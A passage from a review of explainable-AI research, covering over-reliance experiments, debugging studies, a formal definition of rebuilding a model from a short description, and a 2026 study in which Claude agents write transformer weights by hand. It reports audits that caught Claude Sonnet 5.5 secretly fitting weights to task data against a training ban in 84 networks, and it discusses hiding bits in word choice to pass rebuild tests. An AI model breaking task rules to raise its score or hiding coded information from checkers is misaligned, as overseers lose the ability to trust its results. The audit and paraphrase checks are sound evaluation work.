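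In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had already noticed this pattern. The studies that credited explanations with better decisions had used models much more accurate than their users. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model 75%. Anything that made those people agree with the model more often would have helped them. Bansal and colleagues instead matched the model's accuracy to that of people. They recruited 1,626 people online and had those who passed a screening test judge beer or book reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. On the reviews, anyone who always followed the model could not earn the bonus for high scores.

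On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and highlighting the words behind the answer gave 88%. Explanations gave no significant gain over confidence on the other two tasks either. They often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. But on the book reviews, highlighting the words behind the answer improved accuracy on the model's errors by 5%. People working alone could spot most of these errors, so participants may have learned to be careful.

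*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment in which AI predictions generally improved people's decisions on two real datasets, but explanations brought no conclusive further benefit. If the researchers had compared people given explained predictions only with unaided people, they would have wrongly credited the explanations with the improvement that came from the predictions.

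Mishra and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that fit these results. One found that AI assistance improves people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions doesn't improve it further. The other covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Explanations could still help in some situations and harm in others, even if their average effect is near zero.

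### When explanations reduced over-reliance

One reason for the disappointing results may be that people don't examine explanations. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued that people form a general impression of an AI's competence instead of checking each piece of advice, because checking takes effort. They tested ways of making people think first. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

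These obstacles significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably choose one that did less to prevent over-reliance. The reduction was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that the obstacles in that experiment also made people reject more of the correct advice. They suspected that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. People would then have little reason to check an explanation when that takes as much work as doing the task, but they should use it when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easy.

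Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path had no clear effect on over-reliance. In mazes of 50 by 50, where people relied on the AI most, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. The researchers also wrote out the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which contained the same information but was tedious to follow. The list worked no better than no explanation. When they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer,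 though only 15 people saw this version. People over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

So the successful explanations made errors easy to find in a task that was otherwise hard. But a highlighted path is an unusual kind of explanation, because it would have helped people check the answer just as well if the AI had picked an exit at random and drawn the path afterwards. In fact there was no model to understand, since the researchers generated the suggestions and paths themselves. The experiment therefore shows that people can rely on advice more appropriately without learning anything about the model behind it.

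This may also explain the used-car results. The written explanations gave the reasons for a verdict, but participants still had to know what such a car was worth.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports the most encouraging result with experts. Domain experts did realistic tasks using either an AI's predictions alone or the predictions with heat maps. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heat maps. A heat map shows an expert where to look, and she can then judge the spot herself, so the result fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easy. But expertise may matter as much, because most of the discouraging studies used lay volunteers. The error rate alone also doesn't show whether people caught more of the AI's mistakes or just accepted more of its correct predictions.

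Afroogh and colleagues go further and want qualified experts to test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to explain the system's internals. The maze experiments would support this approach if the only aim were to accept good answers and reject bad ones. But the case for looking inside the model is stronger when its answers appear right.

### Noticing, locating and repairing a fault

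Overruling a wrong answer protects one patient or customer, but the fault remains in the model and will produce more wrong answers. Debugging means noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, and fixing it.

Barez and colleagues define debugging utility in the same way as their measure for prediction tests:

$$
D = r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}
$$

Here $r$ is the share of a model's errors that people fix, with or without the explanation. Barez and colleagues also propose separate tests in which people identify the cause of an error or suggest a fix. In the test of identifying causes, participants receive outputs that already contain errors, so they don't have to notice the problem themselves. This can make an explanation look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers notice half of a model's faults, locate the cause of 60% of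 those they notice, and repair 80% of those they locate. They fix $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ of all faults. An explanation that raises the 60% to 90% brings the total to 0.36, so its debugging utility is 0.12. If the experimenter points out every fault, the 0.5 becomes 1, the totals become 0.48 and 0.72, and the utility doubles to 0.24.

The best-known success at debugging is the pneumonia model that Lipton used as an example. Caruana and colleagues built it in 2015 from the records of 14,199 patients. It had this form:

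$$
g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)
$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, and $g$ converts it to a scale where the contributions add up. The constant $\beta_0$ is the starting point, each $f_i$ is the contribution of one input, such as heart rate, and each $f_{ij}$ is the joint contribution of a pair of inputs. No term involves more than two inputs, so a person can view every term as a graph or a heat map.

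The term for asthma lowered the predicted risk. People who knew some medicine could see that this was absurd as a guide to treatment, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The term reflected only the extra care that asthmatic patients had received. The model's form helped with all three steps of debugging. The graph made the problem noticeable, the fault was in a single term, and a person could change or delete that term without changing the others.

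Checking the model's predictions against the patients' outcomes would not have exposed the fault, because the predictions were accurate. This is a problem for the proposal to replace explanation with verification. A doctor could have found the fault by testing the model on asthmatic patients, but only if she had thought of asthma, and the graph gave her a reason to check it.

The pneumonia case is still a weak basis for general claims. There was no comparison group, and the asthma pattern was already known and had kept more complex models out of use for this task. The graph was also useless without medical knowledge, since a reader who knew nothing about asthma could have taken the pattern for a discovery.

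### Faults that people failed to find

Researchers can test debugging more rigorously by planting a fault, since they then know what participants should find. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues damaged image classifiers in several ways and gave people pictures showing which parts of an image had mattered to the model. People failed to identify the defective models from these pictures and relied mainly on the models' predictions. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues planted misleading signals in training data, such as a blurred background, and found that common explanation methods were ineffective at exposing a signal the user didn't already suspect. Finding such a signal is much harder than finding the fault in the asthma case, where a medical reader knew which way the graph should slope.

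People can also miss a fault when they see the complete model rather than an explanation that only approximates what a complex network does. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the weights, and the others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The researchers kept the predictions the same in all versions, with one exception, so that any difference in behaviour would come from how they presented the model.

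The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. To exploit this obvious weakness, the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Some participants saw the model's weights, including the bathroom weight that caused the error.

In the first experiment, as expected, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its outputs. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights followed theirs, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country, gave the same results. The evidence about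 errors comes from very few apartments, and for one of them, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no clear difference to how far people departed from the model's price.

The later experiments suggest that people had probably overlooked the strange apartment because they were busy with the model's arithmetic. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned anything about the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. Deciding first seems to have helped, much as it did with the meals in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. In the fourth, the researchers added a note to the screen saying that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

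A person can therefore predict a model well and still miss its fault, because a prediction test compares the person's answers with the model's, while finding a fault requires comparing the model's answers with the world. For example, a doctor who has learned from the pneumonia graphs that asthma lowers the predicted risk can predict the model's output for asthmatic patients very well. She would score just as high on a prediction test if she thought the pattern was a medical discovery as she would if she recognized it as a mistake.

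People can also reject a model's wrong answers without being able to explain or predict them. The people who saw the blue paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes rejected every wrong answer, but their screens didn't show why the AI had chosen a wrong exit or in which maze it would do so next.

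## Reconstructability: what it means to rebuild a model from a description

Tests of prediction, reliance and debugging need people whose answers an experimenter can score. A rebuild test can be run without people, but the reader of the description has to do more than make a prediction. The describer writes a text about the model, the rebuilder makes a new model from that text alone, and the experimenter measures how much the new model differs from the original.

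### The definition

A model $M$ is *reconstructable* by a rebuilder $R$, within a budget $b$ and a tolerance $e$, if some description of length at most $b$ lets $R$ produce a model whose distance from $M$ is at most $e$. In symbols, there must be a text $t$ such that

$$
|t| \le b \quad \text{and} \quad d(M, R(t)) \le e
$$

Here $|t|$ is the length of the text $t$, $R(t)$ is the model that the rebuilder makes from $t$, and $d$ measures the distance between two models.

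Suppose a model reads strings of ten bits, such as 0110100000. It should output the string's parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even. It gets five of the 1,024 possible strings wrong. Whether the model is reconstructable depends on the rebuilder, the budget, how much the rebuilt model may differ from the original, and how that difference is measured.

The rebuilder matters because "it computes parity" is enough for a programmer, while someone who doesn't know the word needs the rule spelled out. The budget matters because one short sentence can state the rule, but listing the five exceptions takes another fifty digits. If the tolerance is 1%, the rebuilder can ignore the exceptions, since a copy that computes perfect parity differs from the model on only $5/1024 \approx 0.5\%$ of strings. That copy fails if the tolerance is zero. If the distance measure compares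 the models' errors instead of all their outputs, the copy is as far from the model as possible, because it makes none of the model's mistakes.

The definition requires only that a suitable text exists, so one successful rebuild proves that a model is reconstructable. A failed rebuild doesn't prove that it isn't, because the describer may have missed a better text. A language model can also produce a different copy each time it reads the same text, so experimenters need several rebuilds and have to decide whether to count the best result or the average.

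### Outputs, errors, mechanism and internal states

The distance measure determines what the rebuilder has to get right. The obvious target is the model's outputs. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argues that people have to grasp what a model does before they can understand why it does it, and that someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to grasp at least what the model does. But matching a model's outputs is harder than matching its accuracy. Two yes/no models that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20% of them, if they never err on the same input. Anyone who wants to find a model's faults should therefore check whether the copy makes the same errors, because comparing accuracy doesn't show this.

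Two models can also produce identical outputs by different mechanisms. For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, the largest number that divides both, is 12. One program might find it by trying every number from 36 downwards. Another might use the simplest form of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with the difference between the two, so 84 and 36 become 48 and 36, then 12 and 36, then 12 and 24, then 12 and 12. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer.

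The difference matters in practice because experimenters can compare outputs only on the inputs they try. Mehta and colleagues tested their divisor networks on three-digit numbers and warn that such a network could fail completely on other numbers. Someone who knows the mechanism has some basis for predicting where it would fail.

Finally, the target can be an internal state. Natural language autoencoders, for example, rebuild activations. A rebuilt activation is not a working model, and it can be accurate without capturing how the network arrived at it or what the network will do next. Comparing activations number by number can also mislead when the target is a mechanism, because two networks may do the same calculation with their units in a different order and would then appear very different.

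### The gain over a control rebuild

A rebuilder that already knows a lot about a task may succeed without learning anything from the description. A control rebuild shows how well it does from a statement of the task alone. The gain is the distance that the description removes:

$$
G = d(M, R(\varnothing)) - d(M, R(t))
$$

Here $R(\varnothing)$ is the control rebuild. Suppose the control copy disagrees with the model on 30% of inputs and the copy made from the description disagrees on 4%. The gain is then 0.26. The reasoning is the same as for explanation utility.

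The gain can be zero even when the copy is perfect. In Mehta and colleagues' experiments, the control rebuilds also got every answer right on all 13 algorithmic tasks, so the descriptions could affect only other things, such as the size of the network. When the control does equally well, a perfect rebuild is no evidence that the description was good. A zero gain also doesn't mean the model is hard to interpret, because a model that does exactly what any informed reader would expect may need very little explanation.

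### How long is a description?

Information theory measures a text in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Picking one word from a list of 1,024 takes ten bits, because ten questions that each halve the list will single it out. Counting words is the easiest way to measure a text, but it treats a rare technical term and "the" as equally informative.

A description can be much shorter than the thing it describes if the thing has a pattern. In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Wilkenfeld (2019) gives the example of a long sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. To remember it, a person needs only the rule and the first digit. *Kolmogorov complexity* makes this idea mathematically precise. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints an object and stops. That program is about a line long for a million alternating digits, but for the results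 of a million coin tosses it is almost certainly about as long as the list of results.

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Someone who finds a short program has shown that the complexity is no greater than the program's length, but usually can't show that no shorter program exists.

Most real objects combine a pattern with some exceptions. The *minimum description length* method therefore adds the length of a general rule to the length of its corrections. In the parity model with five errors, each correction takes ten bits because it has to identify one of 1,024 strings, so the corrections take 50 bits in total. With 103 errors, listing them would take more bits than writing out all 1,024 answers. A tolerance above zero lets the describer leave out some or all of the corrections.

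All these lengths depend on what the reader already knows. "Use Euclid's algorithm" is enough for someone who has learned it. Another reader needs to be told to keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger until they are equal, and a reader who can't subtract needs a longer explanation still. Theorists often set this problem aside because switching from one programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, which hardly matters for a very large object. Wilkenfeld similarly says that the choice of language matters little if the data are rich enough. But in a rebuild test with a limit of 200 words, the background knowledge a reader lacks could fill a textbook. A language model trained on thousands of textbooks can use descriptions that are far too short for a doctor or a loan applicant, so the length one reader needs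 is a poor guide to the length another needs.

### Separating the model's structure from its interpretation

One way to deal with this is to give the reader's share of the work its own term. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* treats a model as a diagram of parts joined by wires and defines the *compositional description length* of an explanation as

$$
L = \underbrace{L(D) + \sum_f L(f)}_{\text{structure}} + \underbrace{L(I)}_{\text{interpretation}}
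$$

$L(D)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring, $L(f)$ is the number needed to describe each part $f$, and $L(I)$ is the number needed to connect the parts to concepts a person already has. The first two depend only on the model, while the last grows with the gap between what the parts do and how that person thinks.

The paper calculates how many bits it takes to describe the structure of a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and produces four scores, two for animals and two for colours. It counts 8 bits for every weight and 16 for every part or wire.

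| Way of dividing the same classifier | Parts and wires | Weights | Structural cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided part | 3 | 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 |
| A shared part that feeds both animal and colour scores | 10 | 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 |
| The same, without the wire from the shared part to the colour scores | 9 | 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 |

The last version is the shortest. It is also easier to explain, because a person can now work out the colour scores without knowing anything about the animal pathway.

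Shorter structure doesn't always help in this way, because a shorter diagram might use parts that match no concept a person has. The paper therefore counts it as an improvement only if the bits saved on structure at least equal the extra bits needed for interpretation. This condition is sensible but hard to apply, since the bits needed for interpretation differ from person to person. In practice, the paper proposes minimising the length of the structural description, using a code that gives shorter lengths to the kinds of structure people tend to find clear, such as sparse ones. Whether this works depends on a conjecture that humans can understand most of the regularities a capable model uses.

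### Why rebuilding might amount to understanding

This mathematics doesn't explain why a short description that works should have anything to do with understanding. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin claimed that "comprehension is compression". Wilkenfeld carefully defends this idea, arguing that one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation.

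His best example is a student who prepared for a logic exam by memorising an entire proof. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician may not have memorised the proof, but she remembers its main idea and the rules of the system, and can work out the rest. The student might recite more of the proof in the exam than the logician could, but the logician is clearly the one who understands it, because only she can rebuild it from much less information.

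Wilkenfeld also explains that this ability is valuable because data contain accidents as well as patterns, and a short description leaves the accidents out. Someone who stores every data point will carry them over into new predictions.

I think the argument would support reconstructability quite strongly if a person did the rebuilding. But Wilkenfeld says explicitly that his account concerns understanding in people, and that the compressed representation has to be one a person can use. When critics point out that some ways of shortening a proof are useless for understanding it, he replies that a computer might store a proof by its patterns of symbols, but people don't. Someone who lets a machine do the rebuilding can't give this reply.

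Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, object to equating understanding with compression. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical records into three laws of planetary motion, which was a great advance in understanding. A stenographer could also have compressed the records by rewriting them in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about the planets. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding means having a mental model of how things in a domain depend on one another. Someone with such a model can predict things about the domain, and doesn't need to store what they can predict. Compression is therefore a by-product, or "shadow", of understanding, but it can also have other causes.

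They also argue that human understanding is so compact because people have to show others that they understand, and teach what they know, through the narrow channel of conversation. A system trained only to predict well has to do neither, so they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex for people to read. A description budget also imposes a narrow channel, but if machines write and read the text, the channel doesn't favour ideas that people can follow.

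*A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) describes four views of understanding: as compression, as a feeling, as an ability to perform, and as information organised in terms of concepts the person already has. A rebuild test checks compression and performance, but not whether the reader has connected the description to anything else they know. It is easy to construct cases where a reader passes the test without making that connection.

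### A text that rebuilds everything and explains nothing

A rule on ten bits gives 0 or 1 for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible strings, so a complete table of its answers contains 1,024 bits. For parity, one sentence can replace the table. If coin tosses determine the answers, however, describing the rule almost certainly takes about 1,024 bits. This is because there are $2^{1024}$ possible tables but fewer than $2^{1014}$ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than a table, so fewer than one table in 1,024 can have such a description.

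Suppose the describer and the rebuilder agree in advance on a list of 1,024 common words, each of which stands for a different block of ten bits. The describer cuts the table into blocks and writes down the word for each. Since $103 \times 10 = 1{,}030$, a text of only 103 words can hold the whole table. It might begin "kettle Tuesday under marble". The rebuilder looks up each word and recovers all 1,024 answers exactly.

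This model is perfectly reconstructable from less than half a page of text, but nobody understands it. The gain over a control rebuild doesn't reveal this either, because it measures how much information the text supplies, and even a meaningless text can supply a lot. Without the text, a rebuilder could only guess and would get about half the answers right, so the gain is about 0.5. For parity, the gain is zero if the task statement already names the rule.

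A defender of compression can fairly reply that nothing has been compressed here, since 1,030 bits is slightly more than 1,024. The budget therefore has to be well below the size of the table. A budget of 200 words from the same list allows 2,000 bits, which is enough for any rule on ten bits. One of Mehta and colleagues' tasks, the parity of strings of one to ten bits, has 2,046 possible inputs, so 186 words from a list of 2,048 could encode any set of answers to it. Their published descriptions are ordinary technical English and show no sign of such a code, but the budget alone doesn't rule one out. A 200-word budget does rule one out for larger inputs, since a random rule on 20 bits would need 104,858 words from the list of 1,024.

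### The training recipe

Requiring real compression doesn't help with a harder case from Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, though the trained network has millions of weights. The code specifies the architecture, the error to reduce and the procedure for adjusting the weights, and anyone who runs it on the same images will get a network that performs about as well. Yet Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

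The recipe is short, uses terms that engineers understand, and rebuilds the network, but it may be useless to someone who has to rely on the network. A recipe for the pneumonia model would be to fit a model of a certain form to the patients' records. Someone who followed it using those records would reproduce the dangerous asthma pattern exactly, and might not notice it.

One response is that the recipe is only short because it leaves out the data. Lillicrap and Kording think that most of the information in a trained network comes from the world, and that much of it can't be compressed. For instance, people know many separate facts about balloons, and no principle generates them all. If the images counted towards the budget, the recipe would be far too long. But this response fails for tasks where the rebuilder can make the data. For parity, one sentence is a complete recipe: "Generate random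 strings, label each with its parity and train a network on them."

Lillicrap and Kording regard knowing the recipe as a real form of understanding, because it lets engineers build variants and predict the effects of changes. I think they are right, but it is an understanding of how the network came about. Räz distinguishes this from understanding the function a trained model computes and from understanding its inner workings. A rebuild test can't distinguish these three kinds of understanding unless it restricts how the rebuilder works.

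Their paper also suggests that complex networks may have no short description except a recipe for training them. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, where each additional rule still leaves much to learn. If trained networks are usually like Go, most will fail any rebuild test that requires a description short enough to read and a close match to the original, unless the rebuilder is allowed to train.

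### Repairing the definition

Requiring descriptions to be in plain language doesn't stop them from carrying hidden information. The rule would exclude the 103 unrelated words, the stenographer's shorthand, and the zip file, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention as a compression that doesn't obviously help anyone understand the original. But a describer who writes "big" for 0 and "large" for 1 can hide one bit in each choice, so 40 such choices hide 40 bits. More crudely, the describer can write "The answers, in order, are the binary digits of the following number" and then give a number of at most 309 digits that holds the entire random table. This number counts as only one word if the experimenter measures length in words.

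To guard against codes hidden in word choice, the experimenter can require that the score hold up after a paraphrase. Someone rewrites the description in different words with the same meaning, and a new rebuilder works from that version. The rewriting destroys a code based on synonyms but should leave a real explanation mostly intact. Researchers use this kind of check on natural language autoencoders. It doesn't catch the 309-digit number, which any accurate paraphrase would have to copy, so the experimenter also needs to measure the budget in bits or characters. A lower score after paraphrasing doesn't prove that there was a code, because technical descriptions often depend on exact terms and a careless paraphrase may be wrong.

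The training recipe passes both tests, since it is in plain language and survives any competent rewording. It may even pass a test that requires the copy to have the same mechanism as the original. If the recipe also specifies the starting weights and the order of the training data, the copy can match the original weight for weight. The requirement has to apply to the description instead: the text must state the mechanism. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* has a precise version of this. For every part $f$ that an explanation covers, the explanation of that part must be enough to rebuild it to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

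$$
d(f, \hat{f}) \le \varepsilon
$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the part rebuilt from its explanation. A training recipe fails because it doesn't describe any particular part. Experimenters can get a similar result more simply by forbidding the rebuilder to train, as Mehta and colleagues did. Wilkenfeld observes that someone who only knows which button to press to make a program produce predictions doesn't understand much. The ban makes sense because a rebuilder that runs a training procedure is in much the same position.

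Requiring a rebuilt model to match the original's mechanism rules out some good explanations. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking individual atoms, and they predict its behaviour very well. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains allow a similarly simple description for complex tasks, but where one exists, a test that requires every small part to match would wrongly exclude it. The experimenter has to decide how fine the parts should be, which depends on what the reader wants to know.

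These repairs require a description to be short in bits, plain, robust to paraphrase and explicit about the mechanism, but it can still be too hard for a person to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, who never loses track of how 300 simple rules interact. A tighter limit on length might make the description harder to understand by encouraging the describer to coin new terms, which Lage and colleagues' experiments suggest are hard for human readers.

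## Rebuilding whole models from a 200-word description

In November 2026, Mehta and colleagues tried this kind of test on working networks, with descriptions limited to 200 words. They mainly wanted a way to build readable models, and used the test to check whether they had succeeded. A coding agent chose the weights by reasoning about what each network should compute, so every network began as a plan that the agent could put into words.

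### How the agent wrote the networks

On the simpler tasks, each run started from a Python file that defined a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) but left the function for setting its weights empty. The agent filled in the function, ran a fixed evaluation script to see what share of 200 visible examples the network got right, and revised its code. It repeated this 30 to 50 times. The instructions forbade training and any calculation of the answer outside the network. The agent was told to maximize accuracy, but also that a small improvement wasn't worth "ugly complexity".

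Thirteen of the 17 tasks were algorithmic, such as multiplying two five-digit numbers or rewriting dates in a standard format. The other four involved language: sorting questions by type, telling positive sentences from negative ones, spotting paraphrases, and judging how one sentence bears on the truth of another. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 got every hidden example right in all 26 of its algorithmic runs. It did respectably on three of the language tasks, but on paraphrases it did worse than always giving the most common answer would.

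The software couldn't stop the agent's code from secretly training a network, so Mehta and colleagues relied on audits. A separate language model session read every saved network and its log, looking for broken rules and for changes to the weights that a person couldn't interpret. The researchers also altered the task data and reran the code that wrote the weights, since weights fitted to the data would change. Of 1,334 networks by Opus, 1,303 passed this check and the other 31 couldn't be checked. The check caught violations by a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 84 of 1,341 networks, where the weights depended on the task data. It is a solid test for hidden training, but a language model and the researchers themselves still had to judge whether the networks were interpretable.

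### The rebuilds

For each task, a session of Opus 5.5 read the code of the best Opus network and described it in at most 200 words. Two fresh sessions of Opus 5.5 then each rebuilt the network from that text and the task. A control session received only the task. The 17 sets of rebuilds cost about $60 in total.

| | Rebuilt from the description | Control, without the description |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 13 algorithmic tasks | 100% | 100% |
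| Parameters on those tasks, as a multiple of the original's | 1.74 | 2,043 |
| Correlation with the original's errors on the 4 language tasks | 0.74 | 0.51 |

On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks were on average about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The same audits found no sign that any rebuilder had trained its network or read files it wasn't supposed to see.

### The greatest common divisor in 189 words

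Mehta and colleagues printed six randomly chosen descriptions, including one for the greatest common divisor. The network reads two three-digit numbers. For 084,036, it should answer 012.

It first assembles the two numbers. Transformers have parts called attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. Here six heads each copy one digit and multiply it by 100, 10 or 1, which gives $A = 84$ and $B = 36$.

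The network then runs "12 tied rounds of four folds with scales 64, 16, 4, 1". "Tied" means that every round uses the same weights. A fold with scale $s$ replaces $A$ with its distance from the nearest multiple of $s \times B$. In the first round, the nearest multiple of $64 \times 36 = 2{,}304$ is zero, so $A$ stays at 84, and the same happens with $16 \times 36 = 576$. The third fold uses multiples of 144, and 84 is 60 away from 144. The last uses multiples of 36, and 60 is 12 away from 72. The network then swaps the two numbers, so the pair becomes $(36, 12)$. The later rounds give

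$$
(36, 12) \to (12, 0) \to (0, 12) \to (12, 0) \to \dots
$$

From here the pair only alternates, so its sum is always 12, the right answer.

To write the answer digit by digit, the network divides this sum by 100, 10 and 1 and subtracts the digits it has already written. This leaves $X = 0.12$, then $1.2$, then $2$. Each time, it outputs the digit $d$ that maximizes $-(X - d - 0.495)^2$, which rounds $X$ down. If the constant were 0.5, the digits 1 and 2 would tie when $X$ is exactly 2.

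A reader needs to know a lot to get this far. The description mentions Euclid but doesn't explain that folding works because any number dividing both $A$ and $B$ also divides the distance from $A$ to a multiple of $B$. It mentions "4 ReLU knots" without explaining that each ReLU unit can put one bend in a graph, and that the distance to the nearest multiple is a zigzag made of such bends. According to the text, a fold is valid only while $A \le 2sB$. For the numbers 999 and 1, this fails at the first fold, because $2 \times 64 \times 1$ is 128. Readers have to work out for themselves that, with four bends, the fold would then subtract 128, which leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged, and that the network would still finish within its 12 rounds.

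An engineer who knows transformers could probably follow the description with some effort, but a doctor or a loan applicant couldn't. Mehta and colleagues also show another network for the same task, built from a block of three ReLU units that subtracts the smaller number from the larger, repeated 1,000 times. The network with the folds is more compact, but most people would find the subtraction easier to understand. The agent's instructions suggested the number of parameters as a rough proxy for interpretability, but it seems to rank these two networks in the wrong order.

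The description ends with the remark that "the file claims zero errors" on all million pairs of inputs, so the describer seems to have read the original agent's notes as well as its code. Someone describing a trained network would have no such notes to help them.

### What the control rebuilds reveal

The control sessions also got every answer right on the algorithmic tasks, so network size is the only evidence of whether the descriptions helped there. The smallest accurate network in Opus's runs had a median of 166 parameters. For an original of that size, the ratios in the table would mean about 290 parameters with the description and 340,000 without it. But nothing required the control sessions to write small networks, whereas the original agent had spent most of its rounds shrinking a network that was already accurate. A standard transformer of the starting file's default size has over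 100,000 parameters, so a session that kept that size would have produced a network several hundred times larger than the original.

The original runs give a fairer idea of what the descriptions added. In the median run, the first network to get every visible example right was 29 times the size of the smallest one. This suggests that a control session with the same preference for compact networks might have produced networks tens of times too large, rather than thousands. A ratio of 1.74 would still be much better, so the descriptions probably conveyed how to make the networks compact. Mehta and colleagues could have tested this by giving a control session only the original's parameter count. They also didn't report whether the rebuilt algorithmic networks used the same mechanism as the originals.

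The language tasks provide better evidence, because a rebuilder can't match another network's errors just by writing a small or accurate network. The control was written without a description, and its errors still correlated with the original's at 0.51. Some sentences are hard for any simple network, and the same language model wrote both networks. With the description, the correlation rose to 0.74, which closes a little under half of the gap to a perfect match. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, since its 95% interval was 0.18 to 0.26.

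For the task of sorting questions by type, the original network looks for about 400 keyword patterns in order of priority. The description gives the order and some of the words, and the rebuilder had to supply the rest. It also describes how the network fails, for example through "missing keywords" or "the wrong noun winning", which someone deciding when to overrule the network would want to know. The control sessions wrote much longer rule lists for this task, with 207 million parameters, which could outscore the original. A test of accuracy alone would have ranked them higher, although they resembled the original less.

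### Models of brain responses

Mehta and colleagues also had agents write programs that predict how people's brains respond to pictures and sounds. For vision, the program turns a picture into nearly 10,000 numbers, called features. The evaluator fits a weighted sum of the features to brain scans and scores the program by the correlation between predicted and measured responses. The evaluator fits new weights for every rebuilt program, so the description only has to explain how to compute the features.

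The final vision program had 865 lines and scored 0.488. Four sessions that rebuilt it from a 185-word description scored 0.451 on average, or 92% of the original score. The 92% figure overstates the rebuilds' success, because a standard set of edge-detecting filters scored 0.430, or 88%, without any description. The researchers calculated that the rebuilds recovered 37% of the original's advantage over those filters.

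They then removed the part of the predictions that the edge filters could also predict, and compared what was left. The rebuilds correlated with the original at 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.50 for part of AlexNet, a trained image network that scored about as well. So the text did convey something specific to the original. But the rebuilds correlated more highly with each other, at 0.77 to 0.83. Four sessions of the same language model had apparently filled the gaps in the text in the same way, and differently from the actual code. Agreement between rebuilders is therefore weak evidence that they have understood a description.

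The researchers repeated the test on eight versions of the vision program from different stages of the search. As the program grew from 373 to 865 lines, the originals improved from 0.467 to 0.488, but the rebuilds stayed between 0.445 and 0.470. The 200-word descriptions conveyed the main ideas but had no room for the later refinements. Programs that predicted responses to spoken stories showed a similar loss, with rebuilds keeping 87% of the original performance on average. Those that relied on long word lists lost the most, because the lists didn't fit in a short description.

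For recordings from electrodes on the brain, Mehta and colleagues ran five control sessions as well as five rebuilds. The rebuilds' predictions correlated with the original's at 0.63, compared with 0.50 for the controls. The rebuilds also had 3,769 to 3,852 features, close to the original's 3,852, while the controls had at most 1,478. But the description begins with "3,852 dims", so that number alone could explain the match in feature counts.

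### One language model in every role

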